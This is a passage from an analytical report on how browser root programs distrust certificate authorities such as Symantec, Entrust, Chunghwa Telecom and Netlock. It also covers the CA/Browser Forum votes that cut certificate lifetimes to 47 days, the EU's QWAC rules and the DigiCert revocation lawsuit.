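Microsoft handled Symantec more gently. Microsoft (2018) set a cut-off date for each root, between September 2018 and January 2020. Windows would reject certificates that Symantec's roots issued after that date and accept older ones until they expired. Vendors now use this method for most CAs that have a poor record but no known compromise.

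Distrusting only the certificates a CA issues after a cut-off date spares website owners an emergency. If bank.example gets a one-year certificate two weeks before the cut-off, visitors notice nothing, and the bank needs a different CA only when it next renews. Customers leave on their own renewal dates, so other CAs don't face a rush of orders. But any faulty certificate issued before the cut-off also stays valid unless someone finds and revokes it. The method therefore suits a CA whose existing certificates are probably sound. It would have suited Symantec poorly, because the main worry there was about certificates it had already issued.

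The browser also has to determine when the CA issued a certificate. Each certificate has a start date, but the CA sets it. WoSign had backdated certificates to escape the ban on SHA-1, and a distrusted CA could do the same to escape a cut-off. Backdating alone doesn't prove cheating, either. Symantec once backdated a certificate for a customer, and Mozilla found no violation in the date itself, because backdating broke the rules only if a CA did it to get around a technical control.

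For this reason Google bases its cut-offs on the timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, which the CA can't alter. Chrome decides as follows:

1. It traces the certificate to a root that has a cut-off date.
2. It verifies the signed timestamps that came with the certificate and finds the earliest.
3. If that timestamp is on or before the cut-off, it treats the certificate as usual.
4. If the timestamp is later, it shows a full-page warning, whatever start date the CA wrote.

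A CA could still cheat with the help of one log operator willing to backdate a timestamp, because Chrome goes by the earliest one. Unlike a false start date from the CA alone, the backdated timestamp would leave a trace, since it would commit the operator to publishing the certificate by a day that had already passed. If the operator added the certificate late, anyone watching the log could see the mismatch. Leaving it out would also break the commitment.

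Since Chrome 127, companies can exempt their own devices from Chrome's cut-offs by installing the affected CA's root on them, which lets them keep using the CA's new certificates there. This partly addresses Symantec's old complaint about internal systems without extending that trust to other Chrome users.

### Entrust's repeated promises

Entrust was another of the oldest CAs. In March 2024, after someone outside the company alerted it, Entrust found that about 26,668 of its extended validation certificates lacked a required link to its practice statement, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). The Baseline Requirements required Entrust to revoke the certificates within days, even though the missing link didn't help anyone impersonate a website, and Entrust missed the deadline for many of them. It reported in June that all the affected certificates had expired or been revoked.

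Other CAs also revoked certificates late. Of the 136 incidents open at some point between January and May 20, 2024, Wilson classed 25 as delays in revoking website certificates. Entrust's position was worse because it had already promised in 2020 to improve. In May, Mozilla published a list of Entrust's recent failures and asked it for a new plan by June 7, with measurable targets and a timeline. Mozilla also urged Entrust to help its customers replace certificates automatically, since slow replacement by customers was a main cause of late revocation.

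Google announced its decision on June 27, before Mozilla had finished. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2024) cites six years of compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress that had eroded Google's confidence in Entrust's "competence, reliability, and integrity". *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024), published hours earlier, describes Entrust's difficulties with Mozilla and other programs.

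Mozilla reached the same conclusion at the end of July. In an email that Candid.Technology's *Mozilla to stop trusting Entrust's TLS certificates* (2024) quotes, Wilson wrote that Entrust's new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from those it had made in 2020 and broken since. The three vendors accepted Entrust certificates issued up to these dates:

| Vendor | Last date accepted |
|---|---|
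| Google | November 11, 2024 |
| Apple | November 15, 2024 |
| Mozilla | November 30, 2024 |

Google first chose October 31, then moved the date to fit the release of Chrome 131.

Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024) quotes a statement in which Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events had "no security implications" and that their certificates were secure. Bruce Morton of Entrust replied to Wilson in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (2024) that the company was disappointed but would continue its improvement plan.

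To keep its customers, Entrust arranged to continue vetting applicants while another CA, SSL.com, issued the certificates from roots that browsers still trusted. Mozilla supported this. The arrangement looks like the kind of outsourcing that had gone wrong at Symantec, except that everyone now knew which partner needed closer oversight. In January 2025 Sectigo took over the business, and in the discussion *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025) Jeremy Rowley asked who would maintain Entrust's ordering systems.

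Entrust's certificate business went to a large competitor, as Symantec's had. These transfers made the change easier for customers, but they also enlarged two CAs that would be hard to remove if they failed too.

### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company, misissued 12,911 certificates in 2024. The Stack (2025) reported that it then resisted calls to revoke them on time, arguing that this could crash air traffic control, paralyse hospitals and bring down parts of the power grid. Nick France of Sectigo answered that a certificate authority can revoke a certificate with one click. Replacing it is harder for some customers, who have to install the new certificate by hand on old machines.

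If Chunghwa's warning was accurate, it was also alarming. A thief could steal the key to one of those certificates at any time, and the owner would then have to replace the certificate within hours. Systems that can't survive a planned replacement would fare even worse during an attack.

On May 30, 2025, Google announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian CA Netlock. Chrome would accept their certificates only if the earliest log timestamp was no later than July 31. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) repeats almost word for word the reasons Google had given for Entrust, and adds that the two companies' behaviour over the past year showed a "loss of integrity". The decision also affected certificates issued in the name of Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan.

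A CA that is about to lose its customers may see little point in following the rules. Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) therefore warned both companies that they had to comply until Chrome dropped their roots. If they didn't, Google could remove the roots sooner or limit the domains their certificates worked for. Either step would hurt their remaining customers, so the companies still had some reason to comply.

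### Whether size buys gentler treatment

Critics have long suspected that vendors go easier on large CAs. The notice they gave before rejecting new certificates offers some support:

| CA | Vendor | Time from announcement to cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| WoSign | Mozilla | None; cut-off three days before the announcement |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Google | 62 days |
| Entrust | Google | 137 days |
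| Symantec | Google | 253 days from the first proposal |

The comparison is imperfect because WoSign had deceived Mozilla and the Symantec plan required a replacement system. Entrust and the two CAs removed in 2025 are a closer match. Google gave nearly the same reasons for removing them, yet Entrust got more than twice as long. Google hasn't explained the difference, but Entrust's larger international business may be part of the reason.

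Symantec also had advantages before the schedule began. It remained a trusted authority after 2015 despite having issued more than 2,600 improper test certificates. In 2017, Markham initially dropped a complaint about poorly audited intermediates, but reopened it after Sleevi pointed out that Mozilla had demanded stricter audits from DigiCert in a similar case.

The final schedule exempted a few independently run intermediates under Symantec's roots. Google and Apple were the only companies left in Symantec's program for such intermediates, so the exemption probably protected certificates belonging to two of the vendors that judge CAs. The exemption was technically sound because these intermediates had their own audits and didn't depend on Symantec's faulty systems, but it would have looked better if a vendor with no stake in it had approved it.

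Symantec's size delayed its removal without preventing it, which weakens the threat of removal for any CA that can expect to sell itself before the deadline. The delay let Symantec's owners sell a working business for $950 million, while browser users remained exposed to certificates that the vendors had already decided not to trust. The best defense of the delay is that it was for websites and their visitors, and that Chrome eventually rejected all certificates from Symantec's old systems, whereas Entrust's older ones could run until they expired.

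### Whether compliance culture is too vague a ground

Google judged the four companies on how reliably they followed the rules, reported their faults and carried out the fixes they had promised. None lost its place over a single disastrous certificate. A CA could object that it can't tell how close it is to removal, because Google publishes no threshold for late revocations or broken promises. Mozilla had 25 late revocations recorded in early 2024, so a vendor could also single out a company it disliked. And as Wilkinson argued for Entrust, the faults may never have endangered anyone.

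Ryan Hurst defends Google's approach in *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (Unmitigated Risk, 2025). He divides the pattern into three failures: a CA doesn't find the real causes of its faults, doesn't learn from earlier incidents, or doesn't deliver the changes it promised. Outsiders can check much of this against the public incident reports, so the ground for removal is less vague than it sounds. Hurst also rejects the excuse that a fault had no effect on security, because CAs accepted all the requirements when they joined.

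A more practical reason to take harmless faults seriously is that they let a CA practise mass revocation when little is at stake. If a CA can't replace 26,668 certificates with a missing link on time, it would probably do no better after a break-in. A fixed limit on incidents would give CAs a reason to hide faults as they approached it, and the programs depend on CAs to report many of those faults.

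These replies justify considering a CA's whole record, but not leaving the CA to guess when it will be removed. Mozilla gave Entrust a public list of failures, a deadline and a description of what an adequate plan should contain, and then explained why the plan fell short. Google announced its decision less than three weeks after that deadline, without explaining how it had judged the plan. If a vendor gave a warning like Mozilla's before every gradual removal, the CA would know which promises it had to keep, and the vendor could still make its own decision.

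## Changing the rules for everyone: certificate lifetimes

Removing a CA affects that company and its customers, but a new rule can affect every CA and every website with a certificate. The longest dispute over such a rule has been about the maximum lifetime of a website certificate. The limit was generally 39 months at the start of 2017. It is now 200 days and will fall to 47 days by March 2029.

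CAs and browser vendors vote in the CA/Browser Forum on the common limit for certificate lifetimes. A proposal passes if at least two-thirds of the voting CAs and more than half of the voting browser vendors support it. Abstentions count only toward the quorum. Each member has one vote, whatever its size.

| Vote | Proposed limit | CAs for / against / abstaining | Browser vendors for / against / abstaining | Result |
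|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days | 1 / 24 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 1 | Failed |
| March 2017 | 825 days | 24 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 1 | Passed |
| September 2019 | About one year | 11 / 20 / 2 | 7 / 0 / 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15 / 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days, in stages | 25 / 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 / 0 | Passed |

### Two defeats and a compromise

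In February 2017 Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed limiting certificate lifetimes to 398 days, a year plus about a month for renewal. The limit would have taken effect that August. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) lists Let's Encrypt as the only CA in favor. Google and Mozilla voted for the proposal, Microsoft and the Chinese browser maker Qihoo 360 voted against it, and Apple abstained. Microsoft agreed that certificates should have shorter lives but called this limit "too short to be workable", according to The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Unlikely To Vote For 1 Year Certificate Ballot*.

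Sleevi then sorted the objections in a message that *Ballot 185* (Richard, 2017) quotes in full. Eight CAs, Microsoft and Apple wanted more than six months to prepare. Nine CAs and Apple thought 13 months was too short a lifetime for a certificate, and some members gave both reasons. Another 13 CAs had suggested no way to meet their concerns. Sleevi offered more time to prepare but called a limit of 27 months "fundamentally unacceptably long".

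Three weeks later, the members adopted almost exactly that. Entrust proposed 825 days, or about 27 months, starting in March 2018. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) records no votes against the proposal, and Google voted in favor.

Sleevi tried again in 2019. All seven browser vendors that voted now supported a limit of about a year, but the proposal failed because only 11 CAs did, and it needed 21 of the 31 CA votes that counted. One argument in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) was that a mistake could survive for four and a half years, because a CA could check a customer's details and reuse the result 825 days later to issue a certificate valid for another 825 days.

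### Apple acts alone

In February 2020, Apple set its own 398-day limit on website certificates without waiting for a third vote. Clint Wilson of Apple told a Forum meeting in Bratislava that the company's products would reject certificates issued from September 1 onward if they were valid for longer. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record that Apple cited the two failed ballots and its need to protect its users. Apple gave the CAs just over six months' notice, about the same amount it had considered too short in 2017.

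Helme (2020), in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, judged that Safari's share of the browser market, about 18%, was large enough for Apple to enforce the change by itself. As TURKTRUST's withdrawal had suggested, few websites would buy a certificate that iPhones reject. A CA might still have sold such certificates for servers that no Apple device connects to. But Adriano Santoni of the Italian company Aruba understood that Apple would treat issuing one as a breach of its root policy, which could endanger the CA's place on Apple's list. Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, complained that nobody could have inferred this from Apple's public notice, and asked Apple to state it publicly.

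The other vendors soon followed. Google's *Certificate Lifetimes* announced the same limit for Chrome in June and warned that a CA could lose Chrome's trust for exceeding it. In July, Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) said that Mozilla intended to adopt the limit regardless of how the Forum voted. Mozilla had asked the CAs in its program about their plans, and all of them intended to comply by September.

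The CA/Browser Forum voted a week later on *Ballot SC031* (2020). The ballot added to the Baseline Requirements rules that individual browser vendors had already made, so that auditors would check them and CAs would have one text to follow. Four CAs, including Entrust and the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional, voted against it, but defeating it would not have brought back two-year certificates.

A vendor acting alone can only make the rules stricter, because a CA that wants every browser to trust its certificates has to satisfy the strictest rule on each point. If Microsoft had decided to accept three-year certificates, CAs still couldn't have sold them to ordinary websites, because the pages would have failed in Safari and Chrome. Apple's decision was also easy to enforce. It exempted certificates issued before September 1, so no website stopped working that day.

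### From 398 days to 47

In 2025 Clint Wilson proposed cutting the limit on certificate lifetimes in three steps, and Sectigo, Google and Mozilla endorsed the plan. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shows that nobody voted against it. GoDaddy, GlobalSign, Certum and Izenpe had twice voted against a limit of about a year, but this time they voted for a limit of 47 days.

The CAs may have changed their minds because automatic renewal had become more common and the plan gave them almost four years before the last step. They had also seen in 2020 that a majority of CAs couldn't stop a determined browser vendor. By supporting a shared timetable, a CA could at least avoid having to follow several. Google had already told the Forum in 2017 that it eventually wanted certificate lifetimes of 90 to 180 days.

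Feisty Duck's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* explains the 47-day limit as allowing monthly renewal, with some time to spare if something goes wrong. The limit drops in steps in March 2026, 2027 and 2029. SSL.com's *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* gives March 15 as the date for the last two steps. SSL.com moved its own customers to 198-day certificates on March 11, 2026.

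For an organization with 1,000 certificates, the minimum number of renewals a year is 1,000 × 365 divided by the limit in days:

| Limit | For certificates issued from | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 39 months | April 2015 | 308 |
| 825 days | March 2018 | 442 |
| 398 days | September 2020 | 917 |
| 200 days | March 2026 | 1,825 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | 3,650 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | 7,766 |

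These figures assume that the organization uses every certificate until its last day. If it renews monthly to be safe, the last figure rises to 12,000. If replacing a certificate by hand takes half an hour, the organization would spend about 460 hours a year on the work under the 398-day limit and nearly 3,900 under the 47-day limit, or roughly two full-time jobs. An organization of this size will almost certainly have to automate.

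### What shorter lifetimes protect against

A certificate records who controlled a domain when the CA checked. If the domain is later sold, the previous owner may still hold a working certificate for it and could impersonate the new owner's site. The 2025 plan also cuts how long a CA can reuse a domain check, from 398 days to 10. Before the change, a CA could issue a 398-day certificate based on a 398-day-old check, so the information could be 796 days out of date by the time the certificate expired. From March 2029, the maximum is 57 days.

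Short lifetimes also make up for unreliable revocation. Browsers may miss a revocation, but they reliably reject an expired certificate. A thief who steals a key could therefore use it for at most 47 days, even if the victim's browser misses the revocation. But a thief can do a great deal of harm in a day, so CAs will still have to revoke certificates quickly when their keys are stolen.

Shorter lifetimes also let the web abandon weak cryptography faster. Mozilla said that getting rid of certificates signed with MD5, an old hash algorithm, took five years because some were valid that long, and that SHA-1 took three years. Attackers had practical attacks on both algorithms while certificates using them were still in circulation.

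Automation may matter more than any of this. The Baseline Requirements have always obliged CAs to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so every website owner should be able to replace one in a day. Many can't, as Entrust's and Chunghwa Telecom's late revocations showed. People who renew once a year can forget how to do it or miss the date. An automated system that renews every month is tested regularly, so its owner will probably discover a fault before an emergency.

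### Who bears the burden

Robin Alden of Comodo, now Sectigo, spoke for customers who lacked the expertise, staff or automation to cope with shorter certificate lifetimes. In *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, Alden (2017) promised "usable security" and asked whether Google would impose a 398-day limit in Chrome regardless of the vote. Symantec's *Ballot 185 (Revised)* (2017) added that companies plan their budgets near the end of the year and often freeze changes to their systems over the holidays, and that appliances and programs other than browsers depend on the same certificates.

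Certificates need not cost more. SSL.com's customers still pay by the year and receive as many replacements as they need. The main expense is in automating renewal, especially on older equipment that doesn't support it. Feisty Duck found that support for automation was still poor in 2025. Every renewal also risks an outage, and an organization whose automation fails will have only days or weeks to notice before visitors see warnings.

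A small website whose hosting company handles its certificates may notice nothing, but a school or clinic that runs its own old server could struggle. The Taiwanese CA TWCA abstained in 2025 because it considered the last step, from 100 days to 47, "too drastic". AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's warning that some sites might give up encryption altogether. A struggling owner could be tempted to do so because browsers warn less forcefully about an unencrypted site than about an expired certificate.

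That risk is a good reason to watch what happens at 100 days before going further. The sponsors conceded that nobody could foresee all the effects, and they left room to change the timetable. The last step, from 100 days to 47, would also remove only 53 days of possible exposure, compared with 298 for the reduction from 398 to 100, and would more than double the renewals.

### Google's rules without a vote

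Browser makers impose some changes without going through the Forum. Google's root policy of February 2025 requires each root in Chrome's store, and everything under it, to be used only for identifying website servers. CAs had often used the same root for email, software signing and other purposes too. Google expects to finish phasing out these mixed roots by the end of 2027.

Ristić (2025), in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, supports the separation because software sometimes ignores the purpose written in a certificate and because a failure in one use can spread to another. In the 2012 Flame attack, attackers exploited a Microsoft remote-access system to forge a certificate for signing Windows updates, which was possible because the same hierarchy served both purposes.

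The rule also ends the use of these certificates for client authentication, in which the computer making a connection identifies itself with a certificate. Microsoft Teams relies on this when servers connect to each other. CAs can offer such certificates from separate roots outside Chrome's store, but Ristić fears that nobody will require CAs to log them. Criminals could then obtain unlogged certificates more easily and use them against email servers and other software that doesn't check the logs.

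Google also set its limit of two roots per CA, due to take effect in September 2027, without a vote. Some CAs have accumulated many more. Mozilla's *Root CA Lifecycles* lists three old roots with DigiCert's name that Mozilla stopped trusting for websites in 2026 alone. Fewer roots mean fewer keys for an attacker to steal, but a CA with only two has little room for a spare or a successor.

Google gives early warning of many such changes on its page *Moving Forward, Together*. The ideas there aren't yet rules, and most have no timetable. Google says it may drop them after comments or soften them, as it softened the time limit on roots. It takes some proposals to the Forum and puts others directly into its own policy. Forum members unanimously agreed to one such proposal, which makes CAs check domains from several places on the internet. Current ideas include replacing intermediate certificates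 more often and publishing lasting evidence of each domain check. Google also emails draft policies to the CAs and allows about a month for replies.

### Firmaprofesional leaves the browsers

Advance notice didn't help Firmaprofesional. Its old root had seven intermediates that broke the server-only rule, some of them for timestamps or for identifying people, although none had ever issued a website certificate. The timeline in Firmaprofesional's *Chrome Root Progam Policy* (2026) shows how the company let the deadline pass:

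| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Google sends the draft rule; Firmaprofesional doesn't reply |
| March 2025 | Firmaprofesional confirms that it intends to comply |
| May 2025 | Google asks about progress and gets no reply |
| October 2025 | Google sends a new draft and gets no reply |
| February 2026 | Firmaprofesional again confirms that it intends to comply |
| June 15, 2026 | The rule begins to apply to existing roots |
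| July 10, 2026 | Google announces that it will phase out the root |

Google set a cut-off of September 30, 2026, for new certificates. Firmaprofesional declined to seek an exemption or offer a replacement for that root. It decided to leave the browser programs and planned to ask for the root's removal on October 19. By the end of August, it had moved all its new website certificates to DigiCert's platform, and only 948 of its own were unexpired.

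The company had already built separate hierarchies for its different services but had never tied the move to Google's deadline. It blamed this planning failure, and the record of unanswered messages supports that explanation. Mozilla was due to stop trusting the root for websites in April 2027 because of its age, so the root had little time left anyway, but one more small CA now depends on a large one.

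A commenter objected that a phase-out is a penalty and doesn't fix the breach. They argued that Firmaprofesional could have issued compliant intermediates, moved its services to them and revoked the seven old ones. Firmaprofesional had said that revocation would interrupt services unrelated to websites. The commenter asked Google whether a CA may leave a violation in place until its root is phased out.

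### HARICA's customers replace their certificates twice

A postponed rule caused trouble for HARICA, a Greek CA that supplies universities and research centers across Europe. In March 2025, HARICA copied Google's deadline for ending client authentication, June 15, 2026, into its practice statement. Google later moved the deadline to March 2027, and HARICA's engineers changed their plans, but nobody updated the practice statement.

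From June 15, HARICA's certificates therefore complied with Google's rule but broke HARICA's own. An outsider reported the mistake a month later, and HARICA corrected the statement the next day, but that couldn't make the earlier certificates compliant. HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026) counts 66,105 affected certificates. On July 20, HARICA revoked the 63,525 that were still in use.

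By then Google's staff had read the same part of the statement and noticed another mismatch. The statement required each certificate to contain the address of a server that answers queries about revocation. HARICA had stopped including the address in March, in line with industry practice, but had not updated the statement, according to HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates without AIA OCSP URI against CP/CPS* (2026). This mismatch was unrelated to the server-only rule and affected about 235,000 certificates.

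On July 21, HARICA's *Upcoming Certificate Revocation on 2026-07-25* (2026) gave customers four days to replace the affected certificates. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice from the Czech academic network, warned administrators that they had to renew again even if they had just renewed because of the first mistake. Customers whose software supported ARI, a system that lets a CA tell a server to renew early, could have their certificates replaced automatically. Others had to install replacements themselves.

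Many customers rushed to order new certificates just as HARICA was preparing automatic replacements. The rush overloaded HARICA's systems and produced duplicates. Two days before the deadline, HARICA (2026) reported that about 71% of the affected domain names had new certificates. HARICA couldn't replace about 1,500 certificates automatically.

HARICA stressed that neither mistake had endangered anyone. Google's staff called both completely avoidable and rejected weakening the duty to revoke as a solution. They wanted HARICA to test its certificates automatically against its own statement, which would address the cause. A CA's statement would mean little if the CA could rewrite it after breaking it. But HARICA's customers had to replace certificates twice in ten days for no direct gain in security.

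The 47-day limit could make a gentler rule reasonable for such harmless faults. Under that limit, all the affected certificates would have expired by early September, through renewals that customers had to make anyway. The limit wouldn't have reduced the number of affected certificates, because the second mistake lasted almost four months and every certificate in use would have been issued during that time.

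## Who can overrule a root program

The CA/Browser Forum can't overrule a browser vendor, as Apple showed in 2020 when it limited certificate lifetimes on its own. An outside check has to come from legislators, courts, competition authorities or users. The European Union has gone furthest, with a law that requires browsers to recognize certain certificates.

### The European Union's first proposal

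The EU has its own system for approving organizations that issue certificates. National supervisory bodies oversee "qualified" providers, and each country publishes a list of them. These providers can issue qualified website authentication certificates, or QWACs, which identify the person or company behind a website.

In June 2021 the European Commission proposed revising eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, so that Article 45 would require browsers to recognize QWACs. Biometric Update's *Mozilla to Europeans updating eIDAS* reported Mozilla's warning that browsers would have to suspend their root store policies. A government-approved CA might then have stayed in Firefox even if Mozilla wanted to remove it.

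Mozilla said it could no longer keep its security commitments to users under such a law. It also objected to the certificates themselves, which resemble extended validation certificates. No major browser has shown extended validation certificates directly in the address bar since 2019, and Mozilla cited research finding that they give people a false sense of security. For instance, a fraudster can register a company with a reassuring name and get a genuine certificate for it.

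Objections continued as the EU's institutions negotiated the text. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) called it ambiguous and noted that browsers' own requirements were stricter in some respects. OpenSSF (2023), an open-source security group, co-signed an industry statement opposing the text. An open letter from security researchers warned that governments could use the rule to intercept encrypted traffic. A single false certificate from one country's approved CA could have exposed people in every other country.

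ESD (2023), whose experts supported the compromise text, replied that Mozilla was the only browser maker among the ten companies behind the industry statement, and that Firefox had just 3% of the market. That is a weak answer to the security argument, because the law would have restricted the larger vendors in the same way and much other software copies Mozilla's list.

### What the 2024 law requires

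Under the text that the European Union adopted in April 2024, browsers must recognize QWACs and display the identity data in them in a user-friendly way. The law adds that QWACs need not meet any mandatory requirements beyond its own. A browser may depart from its duties only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, or about the integrity of particular certificates. Article 45a sets out the procedure:

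1. The browser vendor takes precautionary measures against those certificates.
2. Without undue delay, it explains its concerns and measures in writing to the Commission, the national supervisory body, the certificate's owner and the provider that issued it.
3. The supervisory body investigates. The article sets no deadline for this.
4. If the certificate keeps its qualified status, the supervisory body asks the vendor to end the measures.

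This procedure would not obviously cover a removal like Entrust's, which Google based on years of broken promises rather than a breach. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, narrows what browsers have to recognize. Browsers may not deny the information in a QWAC about who is behind a website, but they remain free to decide how to secure connections and check domains. In a statement reproduced in the European Parliament's *Amendment 7* (2024), the Commission likewise reads Article 45 as placing no restrictions on how browsers set up encrypted connections or verify the keys for them.

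On this reading, a vendor can still remove a CA from its root store for any reason, as long as it displays the identity data from the CA's QWACs. The critics therefore won most of what they wanted. A court could still reject this reading, because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and the Commission's opinion doesn't bind a court.

Google's removal of Netlock, a Hungarian provider, fits the narrow reading. Google announced the removal in May 2025, a year after the law took effect, and NETLOCK (2025) acknowledged the decision and promised to regain Google's trust. The case is limited evidence because the EU had not yet adopted detailed standards for QWACs.

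### How browsers are implementing it

Dikshit et al. (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, found that the dispute had spread conflicting information and that many arguments on both sides depended on how the EU would implement the law. The Commission settled part of this in December 2025, almost seven months after its legal deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) sets a separate standard for QWACs in browsers and allows a provider to bind a QWAC to another certificate. If bank.example uses such a pair, the check can work like this:

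1. The browser traces the bank's ordinary certificate to its own root store and sets up the encrypted connection as usual.
2. It checks that the QWAC belongs with that certificate and comes from a provider on the EU's lists.
3. If the QWAC passes, the browser displays the bank's legal name. If it fails, the connection still works, but the browser doesn't show the name.

A dishonest QWAC provider could attach a false name to a website, but it couldn't use the QWAC alone to intercept the bank's traffic. This limit answers the researchers' most serious objection and keeps the EU's aim of telling people who they are dealing with.

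The standards apply from January 6, 2027, which leaves time for auditors to check the providers. Mozilla moved sooner, and Keeler's *enable QWACs by default on desktop* turned the feature on for Firefox 153 in 2026, though not for Firefox on Android. The EU has thus overruled the vendors' decision to stop displaying this kind of identity data but left them in charge of their root lists.

### Alegeus stops a revocation

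In July 2024 DigiCert found a fault in how it had checked that some customers controlled their domains. The customers had added a random value to their domain's records, but DigiCert had left out the underscore that should come before the value. The underscore prevents confusion with names that a domain's ordinary users may be able to create. Rowley (2024) counted 83,267 affected website certificates in the company's public incident report. The Baseline Requirements required DigiCert to revoke them within 24 hours.

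Alegeus, which provides benefits portals for American companies, had 72 of these certificates. On July 30 it sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract and obtained a temporary restraining order postponing the revocation for up to seven days, according to heise's *DigiCert*. Such an order stops someone from acting until a court can consider the matter properly, and a judge can grant one without hearing the other side.

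The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides, explains that Alegeus had to show that it was likely to win its case, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of harm favored it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut millions of people off from their healthcare accounts, while a week's delay would do DigiCert no harm. It called the deadline "self-imposed", although the common rules had set it.

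The court didn't have all the contract documents. Alegeus's contract with DigiCert incorporated DigiCert's terms of use, which allowed DigiCert to revoke certificates without notice when industry rules required it. The judge also needed to hear why prompt revocation protects website visitors, since they weren't parties to the contract.

DigiCert received the order about three and a half hours before the revocation deadline. Within an hour, it decided to give all its customers up to five days. DigiCert had already spent hours discussing critical systems with root programs and customers, so the order may not have been the main reason, but it had refused every request for a delay until then. DigiCert later wrote that once it made an exception for one customer, others asked for the same faster than its staff could assess their claims. It revoked all the website certificates by August 3, and the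 parties dropped the case.

Google said it had no authority to grant exceptions to the common rules and left the decision to DigiCert. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) pointed out that Google had removed Entrust a month earlier, partly for late revocations. DigiCert therefore had to weigh a court order against the risk of losing browsers' trust.

The order applied to DigiCert and not to the browser vendors, who could still have blocked the 72 certificates themselves. The court delayed DigiCert's compliance but did not overrule a root program. If such orders became common, vendors would have to do much of the revoking.

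Palmer (2025), in *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation*, suggested two ways to stop customers from using the courts to delay revocation. The rules could shorten the deadline until customers had no time to reach a judge, or vendors could remove any CA that revoked certificates late, whatever the reason. Roman Fischer objected that it would be unethical to make people break the law to save their business. Automatic removal would also punish a CA's other customers for one customer's lawsuit.

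Tim Callan of Sectigo, a DigiCert competitor, wanted DigiCert's contracts to treat such lawsuits as a breach. DigiCert's lawyers answered that courts wouldn't enforce a ban on suing and that the clause might endanger the whole contract. Minutes of the CA/Browser Forum (2025) record one speaker's view that the existing rules should defeat such requests in most jurisdictions. A simpler remedy would be for CAs to keep the relevant contract terms and an explanation of the rules ready to file within hours.

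### What a refused authority can do

A CA might also ask a court to stop a vendor from removing it, a possibility that Antonios Chariton raised in reply to Palmer. Palmer expected the vendor to win. A temporary order usually lasts only days or weeks, and a vendor can delay a removal that long while it waits for a proper hearing.

No CA is known to have sued a browser vendor for removing it. A removed CA could easily show that it would lose business, but it would struggle to show a right to stay on the list. Only Microsoft is known to sign contracts with its CAs, and Mozilla's policy lets it remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason". A competition law claim might be more promising, especially against a vendor with a large share of the browser market. DigitalTrust, DarkMatter's renamed certificate business, made such a claim in its appeal, but Mozilla's committee declined to consider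 it.

Mozilla offers the clearest appeal procedure, but Rescorla explained that the committee would overturn a decision only when necessary, for example if the decision was clearly wrong or the process had serious flaws. Because Mozilla's policy makes decisions about roots "entirely discretionary", few will be clearly wrong by that standard. Google is the only other vendor known to have said who would settle such a dispute, and it named Chrome's own leadership.

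Most CAs in this position will do better to fix their faults and reapply, or to sell certificates issued by a CA that browsers still trust, as Entrust and Firmaprofesional did.

### Vendors that compete with the authorities they judge

Google, Microsoft and Apple all run their own CAs. Wilson's April 2026 notice of changes to Mozilla's list includes Google Trust Services and Amazon among the CAs, and Apple (2022) publishes a policy for its own public roots. A vendor could favor its own CA by excusing the CA's faults or by writing rules that suit the vendor's systems. It could also remove a competing CA and attract its customers.

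DigitalTrust accused even Mozilla of a conflict of interest. Its *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* said search engine companies supplied 93% to 94% of the Mozilla Corporation's revenue, and that two of them ran root stores and had a stake in the certificate business. Rescorla called the link "tenuous at best", arguing that the market was already large and Let's Encrypt gave certificates away, so Google had little to gain by keeping out one newcomer. This is a good answer about the motive, although Mozilla had helped to found Let's Encrypt.

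The committee also decided that people who join Mozilla's public discussions do not have to disclose conflicts of interest, because they only provide information and Mozilla makes the decision. This reasoning is less convincing, since a competitor can choose which facts to report. Mozilla does publicly list many participants' employers, which helps readers judge those participants' comments.

No competition authority is known to have ruled on whether a vendor used its root program to favor its own CA. The largest removals mainly benefited two independent companies, DigiCert and Sectigo. That is some evidence that vendors did not plan the removals to capture the removed CAs' customers, but it doesn't rule out favoritism in smaller decisions, such as which intermediates to exempt from a removal.

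Separate root lists provide a partial safeguard. Google's CA needs the approval of Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla to sell certificates that work everywhere, so those three companies would also judge any serious fault. But Google alone decides whether to excuse the fault for Chrome's users.

### Adding a root on one's own devices

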